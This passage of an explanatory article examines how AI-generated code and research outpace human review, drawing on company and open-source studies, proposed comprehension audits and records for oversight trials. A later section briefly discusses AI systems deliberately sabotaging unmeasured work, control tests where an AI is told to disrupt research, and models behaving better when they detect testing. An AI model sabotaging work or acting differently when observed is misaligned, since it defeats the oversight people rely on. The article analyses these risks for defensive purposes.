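| Changes per month | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious flaws | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Review hours | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Flaws caught | 3 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Flaws that get through | 2 | 8 | 18.8 |

With no extra reviewers, more than nine times as many flaws get through as before, although each change is less than half as likely to be flawed. Even with 500 hours of review, four times as many get through as before. The number would return to 2 if reviewers caught 90% of the flaws instead of 60%, or if the AI's flaw rate fell to 0.5%.

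When the AI is more reliable, each change needs less oversight. Reviewers have to read 50 AI changes to find one flaw, compared with 20 human changes, so a laboratory could reasonably review a smaller share and focus on changes where a mistake would do serious harm. If the AI made only 100 changes a month, there would be 2 flaws instead of 5, and the total need for oversight would fall.

Higher stakes increase the demand for oversight again. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI research speeds up, a single decision, such as whether to develop the next model, could lead to a much larger jump in capabilities than it does today. If the average flaw does twice as much damage, 20 flaws do as much damage as 40 did before.

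A trial can estimate the flaw rate and how serious the flaws are, but the number of changes has to come from the laboratory's own records. An organiser who reports only that the AI-only arm won leaves out both the rate and the seriousness of the flaws.

### Output that outpaces review

Something like the invented example has happened at a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

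Of every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase in unreviewed changes.

The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, so the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But He and colleagues warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal, especially problems that make code harder to maintain. Reversals per developer also grew 1.4-fold, because each developer was making more changes. The study covers one company, and the developers chose when to start using AI.

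Open-source AI projects show a similar but less consistent decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code changes at 224 organisations in early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of changes showed traces of AI, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

| Changes accepted in June 2026 | Share with human review | Comments per 1,000 lines, compared with early 2024 |
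|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 79% | 46% |
| AI detected | 71% | 36% |
| High-volume accounts | 20% | 20% |

The comparison level in the last column is the early-2024 rate for ordinary accounts. High-volume accounts are those that had at least 300 changes accepted in any quarter of the study, whether or not they used AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024. In projects active throughout the period, the rate was still 44% in June 2026, so much of the overall fall comes from projects that became active during it. The gap between the first two rows disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes.

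The fall in comments per line is more consistent, but it doesn't prove that reviewers pay less attention. Regular contributors submitted a median of 2.8 times as much code as before, so reviewers may be writing the same number of comments over more lines. Long stretches of routine code also need fewer comments per line.

The same difficulty arose within a single session in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*. Twelve Microsoft researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. They recorded that the teams accepted one output and modified five, but recorded no decision on the other 27. The teams may have evaluated some of those privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note the decision, so the share of outputs evaluated could be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

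The participants' own accounts are more informative. All three teams complained that they had too much AI output to absorb, and two said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake would do the most damage. An automated system given the same problem produced a complete draft without human help, but nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' work. No group worked without AI, so the time limit alone may have caused the teams' problems.

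### Testing whether people understand the work

Review statistics can't show whether reviewers understood what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research. The auditors choose a finished experiment or a change to a training method, study it, and call a meeting at short notice. The researchers must explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves, and what they found, without using AI to produce their answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows.

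If the researchers fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing releases.

Auditors can check a random sample of projects because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 25% of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance.

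An invented case in the paper shows why follow-up questions are useful. Every routine measure of a team's review process looks good, and the team explains convincingly how its software ranks training runs and promotes the best one. When asked what happens to runs that stop early, the team leader says the software excludes them. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted.

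Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 50 hours per audit. Researchers could cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for access may hesitate to fail anyone. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good research. In another of the paper's invented cases, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because they can discuss its weakness when asked.

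The strongest objection is that AI reviewers may come to check AI work better than people do, in which case insisting on human understanding would only slow research down. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is adequate by itself. A trial could test this by planting errors in AI-written work and giving the same work to people, to AI reviewers, and to people working with AI reviewers.

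### Harms that the score leaves out

Errors such as a bug that slows the fine-tuning script lower the script's score, but other harms don't affect it. An AI might deliberately sabotage something the trial doesn't measure. A project might produce a correct finding that earns full marks but is dangerous to use or publish. A faster script might also produce a model that is less likely to refuse dangerous requests, which nobody will notice if the scoring covers only speed and accuracy.

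A trial based on scores provides little evidence about harms such as sabotage, whichever arm wins. Inspecting the work for sabotage helps, but trials are too small to rule out rare events. If experts thoroughly examine 175 attempts and find no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7% (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). At 1,000 changes a month, that would be about 17 cases a month. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary work.

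Chan and colleagues leave these questions to other metrics. In one experiment, a company instructs an AI to disrupt research in an isolated environment and counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. This tests the safeguards but doesn't measure how often an AI would try to disrupt research unprompted. Tests of models' tendency to misbehave and records of real incidents provide some evidence about that. A company whose AI-only arm performs best should look at these results before it hands more work to AI, because that performance gives it a reason to remove the people who might have noticed a problem.

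### What to record about oversight

Researchers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person checks, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems. A trial meant to inform oversight should record at least the following:

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
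| Errors caught | Log each correction, and have experts confirm that the error was real and rate its severity |
| Errors missed | Plant known errors, and have experts search a sample of the approved work |
| Errors the person introduced | Compare the work before and after review |
| Review time | Count active minutes, separately from steering and waiting |
| Understanding | Ask the person to explain the result without AI, soon after they approve it |

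It also helps to record when each error was found, as Chan and colleagues suggest for companies' real work. Some flaws show up only after others start using a result, so organisers could recheck a sample of results some months later.

Without these records, different kinds of review can look the same. In two imaginary trials, reviewers check 100 scripts, 20 of which are flawed. In the first trial, they repair 12 and break 3 that had worked. In the second, they repair 9 and break none. The success rate rises from 80% to 89% in both, but the first group mainly needs to test its own corrections, while the second needs more time or better tools for finding errors. If the reviewers in either trial can't explain the scripts they approved, they probably found the errors by running the tests, and software could have run those tests without them.
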